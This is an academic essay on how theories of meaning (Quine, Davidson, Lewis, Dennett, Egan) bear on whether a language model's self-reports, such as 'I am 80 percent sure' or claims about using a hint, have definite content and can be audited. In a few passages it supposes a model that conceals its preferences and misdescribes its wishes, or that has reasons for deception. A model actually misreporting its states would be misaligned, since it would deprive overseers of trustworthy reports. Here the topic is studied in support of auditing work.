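# Interpretationist and deflationary accounts of content and what AI models say about themselves

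## Self-reports, content and the question of determinacy

Language models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, produce statements about themselves as well as about the world. A model that answers a factual question may add that it is fairly sure, and a model that has solved a problem may state that it did not use a hint in the prompt. These are self-reports, which are statements by a model about its own states, reasoning, goals or dispositions. They are useful to developers and outside auditors because asking a model is easier than examining its internal workings. How far self-reports can be trusted is partly an experimental question. It also depends on what makes a statement, or a state inside a system, mean one thing and not another, which philosophers argued over long before there were language models.

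Interpretationists hold that the best interpretation of a speaker determines what the speaker means. Deflationists hold that talk of meaning or content is a useful way of describing a system, but does not describe a special relation between the system's states and the world. If either view is right, a self-report may have no definite meaning apart from an interpreter's purposes. It is then unclear what an auditor is checking when they check whether the report is true.

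### How a model produces a statement about itself

A language model is a neural network that works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a sequence of tokens, it computes the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. A program then picks one token at random, weighted by those probabilities, adds it to the text, and runs the network again. *On the attribution of confidence to large language models* (Keeling and Street, 2024) illustrates this with the question of who directed the film *Fight Club*. The program may pick "David" first and then, after the network runs on the longer text, "Fincher". The same process produces sentences about the model's own confidence.

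Training sets the network's weights, the numbers that govern its calculations. In pretraining, an optimisation procedure adjusts them until the network predicts text well across a huge corpus. Posttraining then uses sample dialogues and human rankings of replies to turn the network into an assistant. Millière and Buckner (2026) argue in *The Philosophy of Language Models* that the objective that shaped a system does not completely describe what the system does. They therefore call it a fallacy to infer from this training that the network only predicts tokens.

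The network turns each token into a long list of numbers, called activations, and updates that list layer by layer. The weights stay the same from one conversation to the next, while the activations depend on the text. Researchers with access to the network can read or overwrite the activations. When the network processes later tokens, it also uses stored results from earlier ones. So a statement of confidence can depend on something the network computed while producing the answer, and need not be a fresh guess made from the transcript.

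It is less clear what "I" refers to in a self-report. It could refer to the network, which serves many conversations at once, or to a single conversation, which may run on several machines in turn. It could also refer to the assistant character, a fairly stable profile of apparent beliefs, values and traits that posttraining makes the default, although the same network can play a villain or a ghost. Keeling and Street (2026) use "character" for any such person-like thing that a model simulates. Chalmers, in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, argues that users talk to a virtual entity tied to the memory thread of a conversation, rather than to the abstract model or the hardware. Beckmann and Butlin (2026), in *Where is the Mind?*, object that when a provider switches models partway through a conversation, the new network has to rebuild its internal states from the transcript,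 so the conversation hosts two successive minds, if it hosts any. After such a switch, a report of how sure "I" was earlier would be about activations that the reporting network never had.

### Content, vehicle, determinacy

The content of a statement or state is what it means or represents. Its truth condition, the condition under which it is true (or accurate, if it is not a sentence), gives that content. "The Golden Gate Bridge is large" is true if and only if that bridge is large. The vehicle is the physical or computational state that carries the content, such as a string of tokens or a pattern of activations. An engineer can know the exact numerical values of a vehicle without knowing what it represents.

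Content is determinate when the facts pick out one truth condition over its rivals, and indeterminate when all the relevant facts fit two or more incompatible assignments of content. Indeterminacy is different from ignorance. Someone who does not know what a foreign word means can find out, but if the word's meaning is indeterminate, even someone who knew all the relevant facts would find that they fit more than one assignment.

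Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, distinguishes two questions that a theory of meaning may answer. One is what an expression means, for example that "+" means addition. The other is what makes the expression mean that, for example the way a community uses the sign. Realists, interpretationists and deflationists may well agree on what "+" means, but they disagree about what makes it mean that, and so they also disagree about what makes a particular self-report mean what it does.

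Realists about content hold that a relation independent of interpreters determines what a state represents. Heemskerk (2025), in *Decoding Cognitive Neuroscience*, cites as a tenet of realism that content does not simply derive from our own interpretive activities. The usual candidates for the relation are information (the state reliably occurs because of the thing it represents) and use (the state drives behaviour suited to that thing). Neither is enough without an account of error. If bees as well as flies set off a state in a frog's brain, a simple causal theory implies that the state means "fly or bee", so the frog can never be wrong. Many realists therefore appeal to function, meaning what evolution or training selected the state to do. On this approach, the content of a model's statement of confidence depends on what condition the statement, or the activation behind it, was selected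 to track.

For an interpretationist, to have a belief or a meaning is to be correctly interpretable as having it. Interpretationists judge an interpretation scheme, a set of rules that assigns contents to a system's statements and states, by how well it makes sense of everything the system does. A scheme that predicts the system's behaviour badly is a bad scheme, so interpreters cannot assign whatever contents they like. But two schemes might do equally well, and then no further fact determines which is correct. Chalmers counts interpretationism among use-based theories and notes that such theories often leave many indeterminacies.

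Egan's deflationary account, in *Brains Blog precis of Deflating Mental Representation*, holds that ascribing content to a mental state always serves some purpose of the person ascribing it, and that the state has accuracy conditions only relative to that description, which she calls a gloss. As Mace and Roskies describe her position in *Vehicle realism, content pragmatism*, no substantive relation picks out exactly the content of a state, but the vehicles, the internal causes, are still real. On this view, an engineer and a psychologist could gloss the same report differently without either missing a fact. Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues (2025), in *Deflating Deflationism*, use "deflationism" differently, to mean scepticism about whether language models have minds at all. A deflationist in Egan's sense need not be a sceptic about that.

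### "I am 80 percent sure"

Suppose a user asks who directed *Fight Club*, and the model replies, "David Fincher. I am 80 percent sure." If a human said this, we would normally take the second sentence to express a credence (a degree of belief) of about 0.8. When a model says it, the sentence has at least five candidate contents.

| Reading | What would make the sentence true | How to check |
|---|---|---|
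| Output probability | The network gives this answer a probability of 0.8 | Read the probabilities from the network's output |
| Rerun | The model would repeat the answer in 80 percent of reruns | Ask many times and count |
| Track record | Answers of this sort are right 80 percent of the time | Collect many such answers and mark them |
| Character | The assistant character is confident to about that degree | See whether its conduct fits, for example whether it stands by the answer when challenged |
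| Hedge | Nothing, because the phrase is a convention and makes no claim | See whether the number varies with anything about the answer |

Output probability and rerun frequency are close relatives. Draw a one-token answer again and again from the unaltered probabilities, and its frequency settles at its probability. But the operator of a model usually sets a temperature, T, which enters the formula that turns the network's raw scores x into probabilities:

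$$p_k = \frac{e^{x_k/T}}{\sum_i e^{x_i/T}}$$

A low temperature makes the most probable token more likely to be chosen. With only two possible answers, one that has probability 0.8 at T = 1 appears in about 94 percent of reruns at T = 0.5. Operators may also discard unlikely tokens before sampling. Keeling and Street (2024) suggest that T = 1 with nothing discarded is the least arbitrary setting, but they find no positive account of why frequencies at that setting should reveal how confident a model is.

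The output-probability reading has its own difficulty, because the network assigns probabilities to tokens, not to the propositions one can be confident in. If the question is "Did Fincher direct *Fight Club*?", the network spreads its affirmative probability over "Yes", "sure", "absolutely" and similar tokens. One can add these probabilities up, and can also divide by the total for all yes-like and no-like tokens to exclude strays such as "triangle". But Keeling and Street see no obvious way to combine 70 percent on "Yes" with 12 percent on "probably" into a single degree of confidence. Rewording the question also changes the numbers. So this reading requires someone to make choices, even though it looks the most like a plain engineering fact.

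Reruns and track record give different results when a model repeatedly gives the same wrong answer. In *LLMs learn different forms of metacognition*, Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer (2026) trained ten open-weight models, each with a small readout on its activations, to predict their own accuracy on multiple-choice questions before answering, where accuracy is the probability the model gives to the correct option. They compared the readout with accuracy and with consistency, which measures how far the model concentrates its probability on few options, right or wrong. For one model, Qwen3.5-9B, the readout on arithmetic correlated at 0.99 with accuracy and 0.84 with consistency. On medical topics held out from training, it correlated more strongly with consistency (0.94) than with accuracy (0.81), and it was high on many questions where the model reliably chose a wrong option.

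The medical readout is a number taken from activations, not a spoken sentence, but it illustrates a problem for realists. A realist who ties content to what training selected for would take the readout to be about accuracy, and often mistaken. One who ties content to present correlation could take the same readout to be about consistency, and mostly right. Realists agree that an objective fact settles what the readout is about, but an auditor would need a more specific theory to identify that fact.

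The character reading is the closest to how people interpret one another's words. It also raises the possibility that confidence belongs to a role. Beckmann and Butlin describe an experiment by Gilg and colleagues on a direction in activation space that tracks which tasks a model prefers. For the task of writing a phishing email, this direction is weakly active under the default assistant persona and strongly active under an "evil" persona. If confidence works similarly, a stated confidence level that fits the assistant may not fit the network in its other roles, and a test of the character reading would have to hold the persona fixed.

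There is a decent case for the hedge reading in how models learn. *Language Is an Insufficient Substrate for Quantitative Reasoning* (2026), a position paper in favour of a rival type of model, contends that language models have learned how people express confidence but not how often people are right when they do. Small models sometimes fit this description. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) reports that instruction-tuned models of 3 to 9 billion parameters, when simply asked for a percentage, state near-maximum confidence more than 90 percent of the time, whether or not they are correct. But a number can carry no information and still have content, just as a stopped clock still displays a definite time. The data alone do not show whether the stated confidence is an empty phrase or a definite claim that is badly made.

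Some experimenters stipulate what a model's confidence reports mean. The prompt in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) lists ten phrases with numerical ranges, such as 0.8 to 0.9 for "Highly likely", and instructs the model that each reflects the probability that its answer is correct. *ConfTuner* (2025) goes further and describes a training method intended to make the meaning of "Confidence: 80%" match the model's true chance of being correct. A stipulation of this kind tells readers how the experimenter will score the reply, but most users of a model never see it. The three views disagree about whether the stipulation also fixes what the model's words mean. An interpretationist would want to see the model's other behaviour fit the stipulated meaning, and a realist might ask whether training had given the words the function of conveying it.

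### Content, truth and cause

It is easy to confuse three questions about a self-report: whether it has a definite content, whether it is true, and whether the state it describes causes it. Answering one does not answer the others.

A model might attach "80 percent" to every answer and happen to be right four times in five. Its reports would be true on the track-record reading, even though the number doesn't depend on anything about the particular answer and would stay the same if the questions got harder. Keeling and Street cite a related worry from Stephanie Lin and colleagues, that a model could be calibrated (right as often as its stated confidence implies) merely by imitating a calibrated person.

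Evidence can also show what helps to cause a self-report without settling what the report is about. Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues (2026), in *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?*, gave the model Gemma 3 27B trivia questions with its own answers and asked for a confidence rating. They then took the activations at the line break just after the answer in a low-confidence case and put them into a high-confidence case. The reported confidence fell, although the question and answer had not changed. A transplant between two high-confidence cases had no comparable effect. So something stored just after the answer helps to cause the report. Six measures of token probability together explained only 10 percent of the variation in stated confidence, against 38 percent for the activations at that position. If a report's content depends on its cause, this counts against the view that the report is about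 output probabilities. It leaves open whether the stored state concerns the chance of being correct, the fit between question and answer, or something we have no ready word for. A report caused by this state may also be wrong, since the stored value may itself be too high.

Anyone deciding whether to act on a model's self-reports needs to settle what those reports mean before choosing a test. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026), using the example "I am 80% sure", says that token probabilities, stated confidence and behavioural signals are not interchangeable, and calls for evaluators to specify which they are testing. The choice can change whether a model counts as honest. *Annotation-Efficient Universal Honesty Alignment* (2025) describes honesty as a match between a model's confidence and its actual ability, usually measured by whether its answers are correct.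 A model that accurately reported how often it would repeat an answer would fail this test if the repeated answer were wrong, even though it would have misreported nothing if "I am 80% sure" means that it would give the same answer in 80% of reruns.

The cause of a self-report matters as well as its truth, because an auditor can test only some of the situations in which people will use the model. *Equal Difficulty, Unequal Confidence* (2026) compares stated confidence with token probability on exam questions in English and in African languages, measuring the average gap between confidence and accuracy. The two signals perform about equally well in English, but in the African languages the gap is 0.561 for stated confidence and 0.429 for token probability. An auditor who had tested only in English would have had no warning that stated confidence was less reliable than token probability in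 the African languages. Knowing what produces the stated confidence would give some basis for predicting where it will stop being reliable, though a causal link has to meet further conditions to count as introspection.

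## Radical interpretation and indeterminacy, from 1960

The sentence "I am 80 percent sure" was hard to assess because it could have several different contents. The philosopher W. V. O. Quine argued in *Word and Object* (1960) that something similar is true of all language. He asked what facts could make one translation of a foreign language right and its rivals wrong, and concluded that none could. Donald Davidson and David Lewis extended his question from a speaker's words to their beliefs and desires, and interpretationism about content grew out of their answers.

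### Quine's field linguist

Quine imagined a linguist trying to translate a language nobody has ever translated, who can observe only what a speaker says and what is happening at the time. A rabbit runs past, the speaker says "Gavagai", and the linguist writes down "Rabbit" as a first guess. To test it, the linguist has to ask "Gavagai?" in other situations, and so needs to know which answers mean yes and no. Suppose the speaker's answers are "Evet" and "Yok". The linguist can repeat the speaker's own remarks back and assume that whichever answer this usually elicits means "yes". If the speaker then answers "Evet" to "Gavagai?" when a rabbit is in view and "Yok" when there is only an owl, this supports the guess.

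Evidence of this kind matches whole sentences with whole sentences. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Indeterminacy of Translation and Radical Interpretation* explains that it leaves open what the word "gavagai" refers to. Whenever a rabbit is in view, so are an undetached part of a rabbit and a brief time slice of one, and anyone who points at the rabbit points at all of these. The linguist cannot rule out rabbit parts by pointing to the ear and then the foot and asking whether this gavagai is the same as that one. The ear and the foot are different parts, so the answer "yes" counts against rabbit parts only if the native phrase used in the question is translated as "is the same as". A rival linguist can translate that phrase as "is part of the same rabbit as", and then "yes" fits rabbit parts too.

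Quine's general thesis was that two translation manuals could both fit everything speakers are disposed to say, in any circumstances, yet translate many sentences in ways that are in no sense equivalent. He also argued for this without relying on the rabbit example. Observations never settle a scientific theory, because one can keep any part of it by adjusting another. So two linguists who hold the same theory of the world could translate every observation sentence the same way, yet one could attribute that theory to the speakers while the other attributed a rival theory with the same observable consequences. One manual might then translate some sentences as true statements and the other translate the same sentences as false ones.

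Noam Chomsky objected that the indeterminacy of translation is only the ordinary gap between evidence and theory, which gives no reason to doubt that there are facts about tables and trees. Quine replied that translation has an additional gap. Even if we settle on a complete physical theory, so that all the physical facts are fixed, two conflicting translation manuals still fit those facts. He held that physical facts determine all the facts, and he concluded that neither manual is the correct one. Robert Kirk thought that this begged the question, because the conclusion follows only if the only facts about translation are facts about what prompts people to accept or reject sentences.

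I think Kirk's objection matters more for language models than it did for Quine's natives. Quine deliberately limited his linguist to observable behaviour, because he was interested in usage that a community teaches and can check. But researchers can record every activation in a model. If those records bear on meaning, establishing indeterminacy requires showing that rival schemes fit the model's activations as well as its behaviour.

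### The permutation argument

Williams (2012), in *Davidson on reference*, describes a simple way to produce rival schemes for any language, which is to shift what every name refers to and shift every predicate to compensate. Suppose a world contains only a fox, a pond and a rock, and a language has a name for each and two predicates. Let f be the rule that takes the fox to the pond, the pond to the rock, and the rock to the fox.

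| Expression | Ordinary scheme | Shifted scheme |
|---|---|---|
| "Fox" | refers to the fox | refers to the pond |
| "Pond" | refers to the pond | refers to the rock |
| "Rock" | refers to the rock | refers to the fox |
| "moves" | applies to the fox | applies to the pond |
| "is wet" | applies to the fox and the pond | applies to the pond and the rock |

"Fox moves" is true on the ordinary scheme. On the shifted scheme "Fox" refers to the pond and "moves" applies to the pond, so the sentence is true again. "Rock is wet" is false on the ordinary scheme, and it is false on the shifted one because "Rock" now refers to the fox and "is wet" applies only to the pond and the rock. The other four simple sentences also keep their truth values. In general, suppose a name refers to a and a predicate applies to the set E. The shifted scheme replaces a with f(a), and E with the set f(E) that f produces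 from it. Because f never sends two objects to the same place,

$$f(a) \in f(E) \iff a \in E$$

Sentences built with "not" and "and" keep their truth values because those values depend only on the truth values of the parts. "Something moves" stays true because f always turns a set with members into a set with members. "Everything is wet" stays false because f turns a set into the whole domain only if it was already the whole domain.

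The match can extend beyond the actual circumstances. Williams describes the shifted predicate in general terms, so that "moves" applies to whatever f assigns to something that moves. "Fox moves" is then true, in any circumstances, if and only if the fox moves. So the permutation changes what the words refer to but not the truth conditions of whole sentences.

*The Price of Inscrutability* separates two premises in this argument that reference is indeterminate. The technical premise, which can be settled mathematically, is that many assignments of reference yield the right results for whole sentences. The controversial premise, about what constrains interpretation, is that an assignment of reference only has to get whole sentences right. A realist who thinks that a causal link ties the word "Fox" to foxes will reject this second premise.

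The same construction works for a model's internal variables. Suppose there are three. On the ordinary scheme, "my confidence" refers to v₁, which is 0.9, "my familiarity with the topic" refers to v₂, which is 0.2, and "my reliance on the hint" refers to v₃, which is 0.7. "Is high" applies to variables above 0.5, which are v₁ and v₃. A second scheme replaces v₁ with v₂, v₂ with v₃, and v₃ with v₁ throughout, so "is high" applies to v₂ and v₁.

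| Self-report | Ordinary scheme | Shifted scheme | Truth value on both |
|---|---|---|---|
| "My confidence is high" | v₁ is one of v₁, v₃ | v₂ is one of v₁, v₂ | True |
| "My familiarity is high" | v₂ is not one of v₁, v₃ | v₃ is not one of v₁, v₂ | False |
| "My reliance on the hint is high" | v₃ is one of v₁, v₃ | v₁ is one of v₁, v₂ | True |

An experiment on the model cannot separate these schemes. If a researcher lowers v₁ to 0.1, "My confidence is high" becomes false on the ordinary scheme. It also becomes false on the shifted scheme, because "is high" then no longer applies to v₂. Experiments can still count against a scheme that moves "my confidence" to v₂ but leaves "is high" alone. That scheme makes the report true only if v₂ is above 0.5, so it is a poor one if the report follows v₁ whatever happens to v₂. Experiments cannot rule out a scheme whose changes fully compensate for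 each other, but an auditor can usually accept this, because the auditor needs the truth condition of the whole report.

### Davidson's procedure

Davidson was Quine's student. In work from 1973 onwards, he replaced the translation manual with a theory that gives the conditions under which a speaker's sentences are true. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the procedure begins with observing which sentences a speaker holds true and when. For example, an interpreter might observe that a speaker holds "Es regnet" true at a given time if and only if it is raining nearby. An interpreter can know that someone accepts a sentence without knowing what it means or what the person believes, so the evidence does not presuppose what the interpreter is trying to find out.

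The interpreter then looks for a theory of truth modelled on the work of the logician Alfred Tarski. The theory has a finite number of axioms, for example that "Der Schnee" refers to snow and that "ist weiss" applies to white things. The interpreter can use these axioms to derive, for each sentence s of the language, a theorem of the form "s is true if and only if p", where p is a sentence of the interpreter's own language. Williams shows what the axioms about words contribute with an example in which ten names and ten predicates make 100 simple sentences. A theory with a separate axiom for each sentence, plus one each for "not" and "and", needs 102 axioms, while a theory with an axiom for each word needs 22. Anyone who learns one more name can immediately understand ten more sentences. For Davidson, reference is only a device for deriving the truth conditions of sentences.

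For theorems of the form "s is true if and only if p", Tarski required p to translate s. Davidson could not require this, because he wanted to explain meaning rather than assume it. He required instead that the theorems be true and that the theory as a whole fit the evidence as well as possible. Truth alone is too weak a requirement, because "'Snow is white' is true if and only if grass is green" is itself true. The interpreter excludes this theorem by checking how speakers use the same words in other sentences, and finding that they use the word for snow where there is snow and not where there is grass.

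The main difficulty is that people hold a sentence true partly because of what it means and partly because of what they believe, and the interpreter starts out knowing neither. Davidson's *Belief and the basis of meaning* (1974) therefore requires the theory to interpret a speaker's utterances and specify some of the speaker's beliefs at the same time. Charity makes this possible. The interpreter provisionally assumes that someone standing in the rain believes that it is raining, and works out from this what "Es regnet" means. Later evidence may force a revision. Sometimes it is better to attribute a mistaken belief to the speaker, if that makes the speaker easier to understand than a strange meaning would.

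Even then, some choices remain. Suppose a woman regularly calls emeralds "blue". One interpreter might take her to mean green and be right about emeralds, while another takes her to mean blue and be wrong about them. Davidson thought either interpretation would do, provided the interpreter applied it consistently. This difference is more serious than a permutation, because her sentence is true on one interpretation and false on the other. There is the same choice between the rerun and track-record readings of a model's "I am sure" when the model reliably repeats a wrong answer.

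Davidson counts this as indeterminacy rather than ignorance of what the speaker means. Gross (2012), in *Davidson, first-person authority, and the evidence for semantics*, traces this view to the premise that the evidence open to a radical interpreter exhausts the facts about meaning, because meaning is essentially public. (Davidson also had to explain why speakers usually know what they themselves mean.) Gross suggests that evidence neither the interpreter nor the speaker can readily observe, such as findings from psycholinguistics and the neuroscience of language, challenges the premise. Recordings of a model's activations are similar evidence. If Davidson is right, these recordings can help someone predict what a model will say, but they can't show that one of two equally good interpretations is the correct one.

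### Lewis and Karl

Lewis (1974), in *Radical Interpretation*, started from more evidence and proposed more constraints, six in all. He imagined that we know every physical fact about a subject, Karl, and, to begin with, nothing else. These facts include Karl's movements and the sounds he makes, every particle in his body, his whole history, and what would have happened in other circumstances. From them we are to work out his beliefs, his desires and the meanings of his sentences. Lewis was asking "how do the facts determine these facts?", not how anyone could discover them. He presupposed that two Karls who were physically alike in every way could not differ in what they believed or meant.

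| Constraint | What it links | Requirement |
|---|---|---|
| Charity | Karl's life history and his attitudes | He believes and desires what he ought to, by our lights, with allowance for errors that his history makes understandable |
| Rationalization | His behaviour and his attitudes | His beliefs and desires give him good reasons for what he does |
| Truthfulness | His attitudes and his meanings | He wants to utter a sentence only if it is true, and takes his partners in conversation to want the same |
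| Generativity | His meanings alone | Finite and fairly simple rules yield the truth conditions of his sentences |
| Manifestation | His behaviour and his beliefs as he would word them | He is normally disposed to say what he believes |
| Triangle | His attitudes in his words, the same attitudes in ours, and his meanings | A belief is the same whichever language expresses it |

Lewis took these principles from common sense and thought that they define belief, desire and meaning. Something counts as Karl's system of beliefs, desires and meanings if and only if it more or less conforms to them. It is possible that nothing does, in which case Karl has no beliefs.

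Lewis criticised Davidson for putting too much weight on language. He preferred to start with everything that Karl, the person being interpreted, does, including speech. He would work out Karl's beliefs and desires from the principles of Charity and Rationalization, and then work out meanings through Truthfulness. If Karl wants to avoid shouting "Ionlay!" unless a lion is present, and expects others to follow the same policy, then "Ionlay!" means that a lion is present. This order is awkward for a chatbot, because almost everything it does is speech, and an interpreter has little else from which to work out its beliefs first. A model that runs programs or makes purchases gives an interpreter more to go on. Chalmers has since restated the project, starting from the computational facts about a system.

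Under Lewis's Manifestation principle, Karl's words show what he believes unless he has some reason for deception or secrecy. So an auditor who follows Lewis needs other evidence that a model has no such reason before inferring its beliefs from its self-reports.

In *Postscripts to "Radical Interpretation"*, Lewis (1983) conceded that he had stated the problem too individualistically, because there are others of the same kind as Karl, the person being interpreted. It's unclear who else would be of a language model's kind. Candidates include other conversations with the same network, other networks with similar training, and the people whose writing the network learned from, and these might support different interpretations.

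### The replies, and words for inner states

When a speaker says "Es regnet", the interpreter can look at the weather, but when a speaker says "I am unsure", there is nothing they can both observe. The interpreter could rely on charity alone, assuming that the speaker is usually right about being unsure and taking "unsure" to mean whatever state usually accompanies the word. But this makes the reports mostly true by construction, so an auditor can't use the interpretation to test their accuracy. A researcher with a probe can observe a state inside a model, somewhat as the interpreter observes the rain, but still has to decide whether "unsure" refers to that state.

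Quine accepted indeterminacy. In practice, he thought, a translator chooses between manuals by empathy. She would talk about rabbits herself, so she assumes that the natives do too. That makes conversation easier but doesn't make her manual the correct one. He also held that translations of a sentence can diverge less the more directly the sentence depends on what people can observe. "Gavagai" depends on it closely and "I am unsure" hardly at all, so we should expect translations to diverge most for words about inner states. Indeterminacy is also a bigger practical problem for these words. A rabbit hunter doesn't need to know whether the natives speak of rabbits or rabbit parts, but someone about to act on a model's answer needs to know whether "I am sure" means that the answer is correct or only that the model would repeat it. Speech dispositions might still help. If a model withdraws "I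 am sure" on learning that its answer is wrong, even though it would give the same answer again in a fresh conversation, that favours the first reading.

Davidson thought indeterminacy was harmless. Water freezes at 32 degrees Fahrenheit or 0 degrees Celsius, and nobody concludes from this that there are no facts about temperature. Similarly, we could take "Rome" to refer to an area 100 miles south of Rome, and "is a city in Italy" to apply to areas 100 miles south of Italian cities, and every sentence would keep its truth value. The comparison works well for permutations, because the rule f converts one scheme into the other without loss, just as a formula converts Celsius into Fahrenheit.

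The comparison with temperature scales works less well for cases like the emeralds. *On the nature of meaning and its indeterminacy* (1995) distinguishes indeterminacy of reference from indeterminacy of truth, and asks whether each has an equivalent in measurement. Two interpreters who disagree about whether the woman's sentence is true can still convert between their accounts, but only if each also records what they took her to mean and to believe. Saying only that a self-report is accurate would then be like saying "30 degrees" without naming the scale. Some rival readings of a self-report concern different quantities, and choosing between them is more like choosing whether to measure temperature or pressure. In the medical questions that Yax and colleagues used, for example, a model's accuracy and its consistency diverged, so no formula converts one into the other.

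Lewis's view changed over time. In 1974 he granted that the meanings of words might be indeterminate even if those of whole sentences were not. He also granted that several compromises might be equally good when no scheme satisfies all the constraints, as may happen with the confused desires of a compulsive thief. But he did not accept that two schemes could both fit perfectly and still differ over beliefs, desires or truth conditions. If anyone proved that they could, he would conclude "that we have not yet found all the constraints". He called this his credo, and it is more a statement of faith than an argument.

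Hilary Putnam then used permutations to attack realism about the world in general. PhilPapers' *The Model-Theoretic Argument* summarises the idea with an example: "cat" might apply to cherries, given suitable changes to the interpretation of other words. Putnam inferred that a theory which met all our standards could not be false, because some interpretation would always make it true. Lewis (1984), in *Putnam's Paradox*, answered that the referents themselves supply a missing constraint on interpretation. Most collections of things are miscellaneous, such as some coffee, a nearby sparrow and a left shoe. A few follow real similarities and differences in nature, and these are more eligible as referents. Eligibility is a matter of degree, and an interpreter has to weigh it against making the speaker's theory true.

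Putnam's ready reply was that a statement of this constraint is just more theory, and its words can be reinterpreted too. Lewis thought this a misunderstanding. The constraint requires that the correct interpretation actually assign eligible referents, whether or not anyone has stated the rule, and not that a sentence about eligibility come out true. I find this convincing as far as it goes, but Lewis still needs facts about which things are natural, and he took some of these facts to be primitive.

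Lewis's account has an advantage with words for inner states, because its evidence always included Karl's insides. Naturalness also rules out the shifted scheme for the three variables, where "is high" means something like "comes next after a variable whose value is above 0.5". That is a much less natural property than having a value above 0.5. But naturalness does little to settle whether "sure" is about accuracy or consistency, since both seem reasonably natural. We might also have no word for the variables that matter most to how a network works, and then the most eligible referent might fit poorly with how people use "sure". So naturalness mostly removes an indeterminacy that an auditor could have ignored anyway.

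### Planners and rewards

Self-reports about goals raise the problem of indeterminacy in a form that allows proof. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, asked whether an observer can infer an agent's preferences from its behavior. They asked because engineers would like AI systems to learn people's preferences by watching them. This is difficult because people often act against their own preferences.

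Their model has three parts. A policy π gives the agent's action in each state. A reward function R gives every action in every state a number between −1 and 1, which represents how much the agent wants it. A planner p takes a reward function and returns a policy, so it contains all of the agent's rationality and biases. A pair (p, R) is compatible with the agent's behaviour if p(R) = π. The observer already knows the entire policy, so more watching would add nothing.

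Suppose a model can either disclose that it used a hint or keep quiet, and it always discloses. At least three pairs are compatible with this behavior.

| Planner | Reward for disclosing | Reward for keeping quiet | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rational: takes the option with the highest reward | 1 | 0 | Disclose |
| Anti-rational: takes the option with the lowest reward | −1 | 0 | Disclose |
| Indifferent: discloses whatever the rewards are | 0 | 0 | Disclose |

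The trick works for any agent. Armstrong and Mindermann define the negative of a planner by −p(R) = p(−R), so −p(−R) = p(R) because the two minus signs cancel. An indifferent planner can be paired with any reward function, so behaviour alone places no limit on what the agent might want. As a result, whatever someone does on the agent's behalf, some reward function makes their loss at least half the worst possible loss.

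Asking the agent does not solve this problem. A state in the model can include the whole history so far, including conversation, so the answer "I wanted to tell you" is another action for the planner to produce. An anti-rational agent that wanted to keep quiet and to misdescribe its wishes would say the same. Armstrong and Mindermann also argue against relying on people's own accounts because people's judgments about their own values can change with something as trivial as the order of the questions.

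When too many hypotheses fit the data, the usual remedy is to prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure a thing's complexity by the length of the shortest computer program that outputs a description of it. Running the planner in any compatible pair on its reward function produces the policy, so no pair can be much simpler than the policy itself. The indifferent pair is close to that minimum, because it is just the policy plus an instruction to ignore rewards. Reversing both signs in any pair, however realistic, adds only a few more symbols. In the disclosure example, the three programs are each a few lines long, so a preference for short programs gives no good reason to pick one over the others.

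The result assumes a reasonable programming language, in which operations such as reversing a sign are short. Program length depends on the language, and one could rig a language so that the correct pair had the shortest description. They also believe that a realistic account of a human being is far from the simplest one, because it has to specify the exact size of many biases, such as how much more irrelevant numbers sway what people will pay for chocolate than for wine. They argue for this claim but state it as a conjecture, and the problem about signs does not depend on it.

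This falls short of the proof that Lewis said he would not accept, because Armstrong and Mindermann use behaviour alone, while Lewis allowed all the physical facts, and his Charity and Rationalization principles would exclude the anti-rational planner from the start. Still, their conclusion is close to his. People largely agree about what others want, so they must share assumptions about what counts as roughly rational behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann call these normative assumptions, and nobody could derive them from observation alone. Charity is one such assumption. It may well be sensible for human beings, but there is less reason to be confident in it for a system with a very different history.

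Looking inside the agent would help in part. An indifferent agent has no need to store a comparison of its options, so if a researcher found stored values for disclosing and keeping quiet, and could change the choice by changing them, indifference would be a bad description of the agent. The sign of the values is harder to settle. Suppose they are −1 for disclosing and 0 for keeping quiet, and the mechanism picks the lower one. If we describe the numbers as rewards, the model acts against its own wishes. If we describe them as penalties, it sensibly picks the smaller penalty. The mechanism is the same under both descriptions, so to prefer one, the researcher would have to look at what else the numbers do, such as whether the model learns to repeat actions with low values or to avoid them. Even then, the researcher would be assuming that an agent tends to repeat what it wants.

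## The intentional stance, from 1971

The philosopher Daniel Dennett based a theory of belief on the kind of assumption about rationality that Armstrong and Mindermann found necessary. He argued that we treat people, animals and some machines as rational because doing so lets us predict them. In his view, any system we can reliably predict this way is a believer in the fullest sense.

### Three ways to predict a chess computer

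In *Intentional Systems*, Dennett (1971) considers someone playing chess against a computer who wants to predict its next move. Suppose the player has left a knight where the computer can capture it.

From the physical stance, the player would apply the laws of physics to the state of the circuits to work out what the machine will print. This would work in principle, even for a broken machine, but there are far too many variables to track. From the design stance, the player ignores what the machine is made of, assumes that it works as designed, and follows the program's instructions by hand. This prediction fails if a part breaks. The method was already impractical in 1971 because the best chess programs had become too complex for their own designers to predict this way.

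From the intentional stance, the player asks what the best move would be for something that wants to win, knows the rules and can see the board. If capturing the knight would lead to losing a rook, and the computer looks far enough ahead to find this out, the player predicts it will leave the knight alone. This takes much less work but is riskier, because a badly designed program might capture the knight anyway.

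Dennett (1981) sets out the general procedure in *True Believers*. The interpreter first decides to treat the system as a rational agent, then works out what beliefs and desires it ought to have, given its situation and purpose. Finally, the interpreter predicts that the system will do what would further those desires if those beliefs were true. The main rule for beliefs is to attribute every truth relevant to the system's interests that its experience has made available. For example, someone who watched a friend load a gun believes that the gun is loaded. A false belief needs a special explanation, such as a normally reliable person having told the believer something untrue. The interpreter starts by assuming perfect rationality and lowers the estimate when predictions fail.

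This is close to Davidson's principle of charity, but Dennett applies it to everything a system does, even if the system has no language. We can predict without knowing anything about mouse brains that a mouse will avoid the hole where a cat is waiting and go to the one with the cheese.

### What counts as a believer

In 1971 Dennett left open whether the chess computer really has beliefs, because the prediction is the same whatever we call the things we ascribe to it. By 1981 he went further and held that to believe something is to be a system whose most predictive interpretation includes that belief.

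This view seems to count far too many things as believers. A lectern, for example, behaves exactly like a rational agent that thinks it is at the centre of the civilised world and wants to stay there. Dennett replied that we learn nothing new from this interpretation, because we already knew that the lectern would stay put and chose its beliefs and desires to fit.

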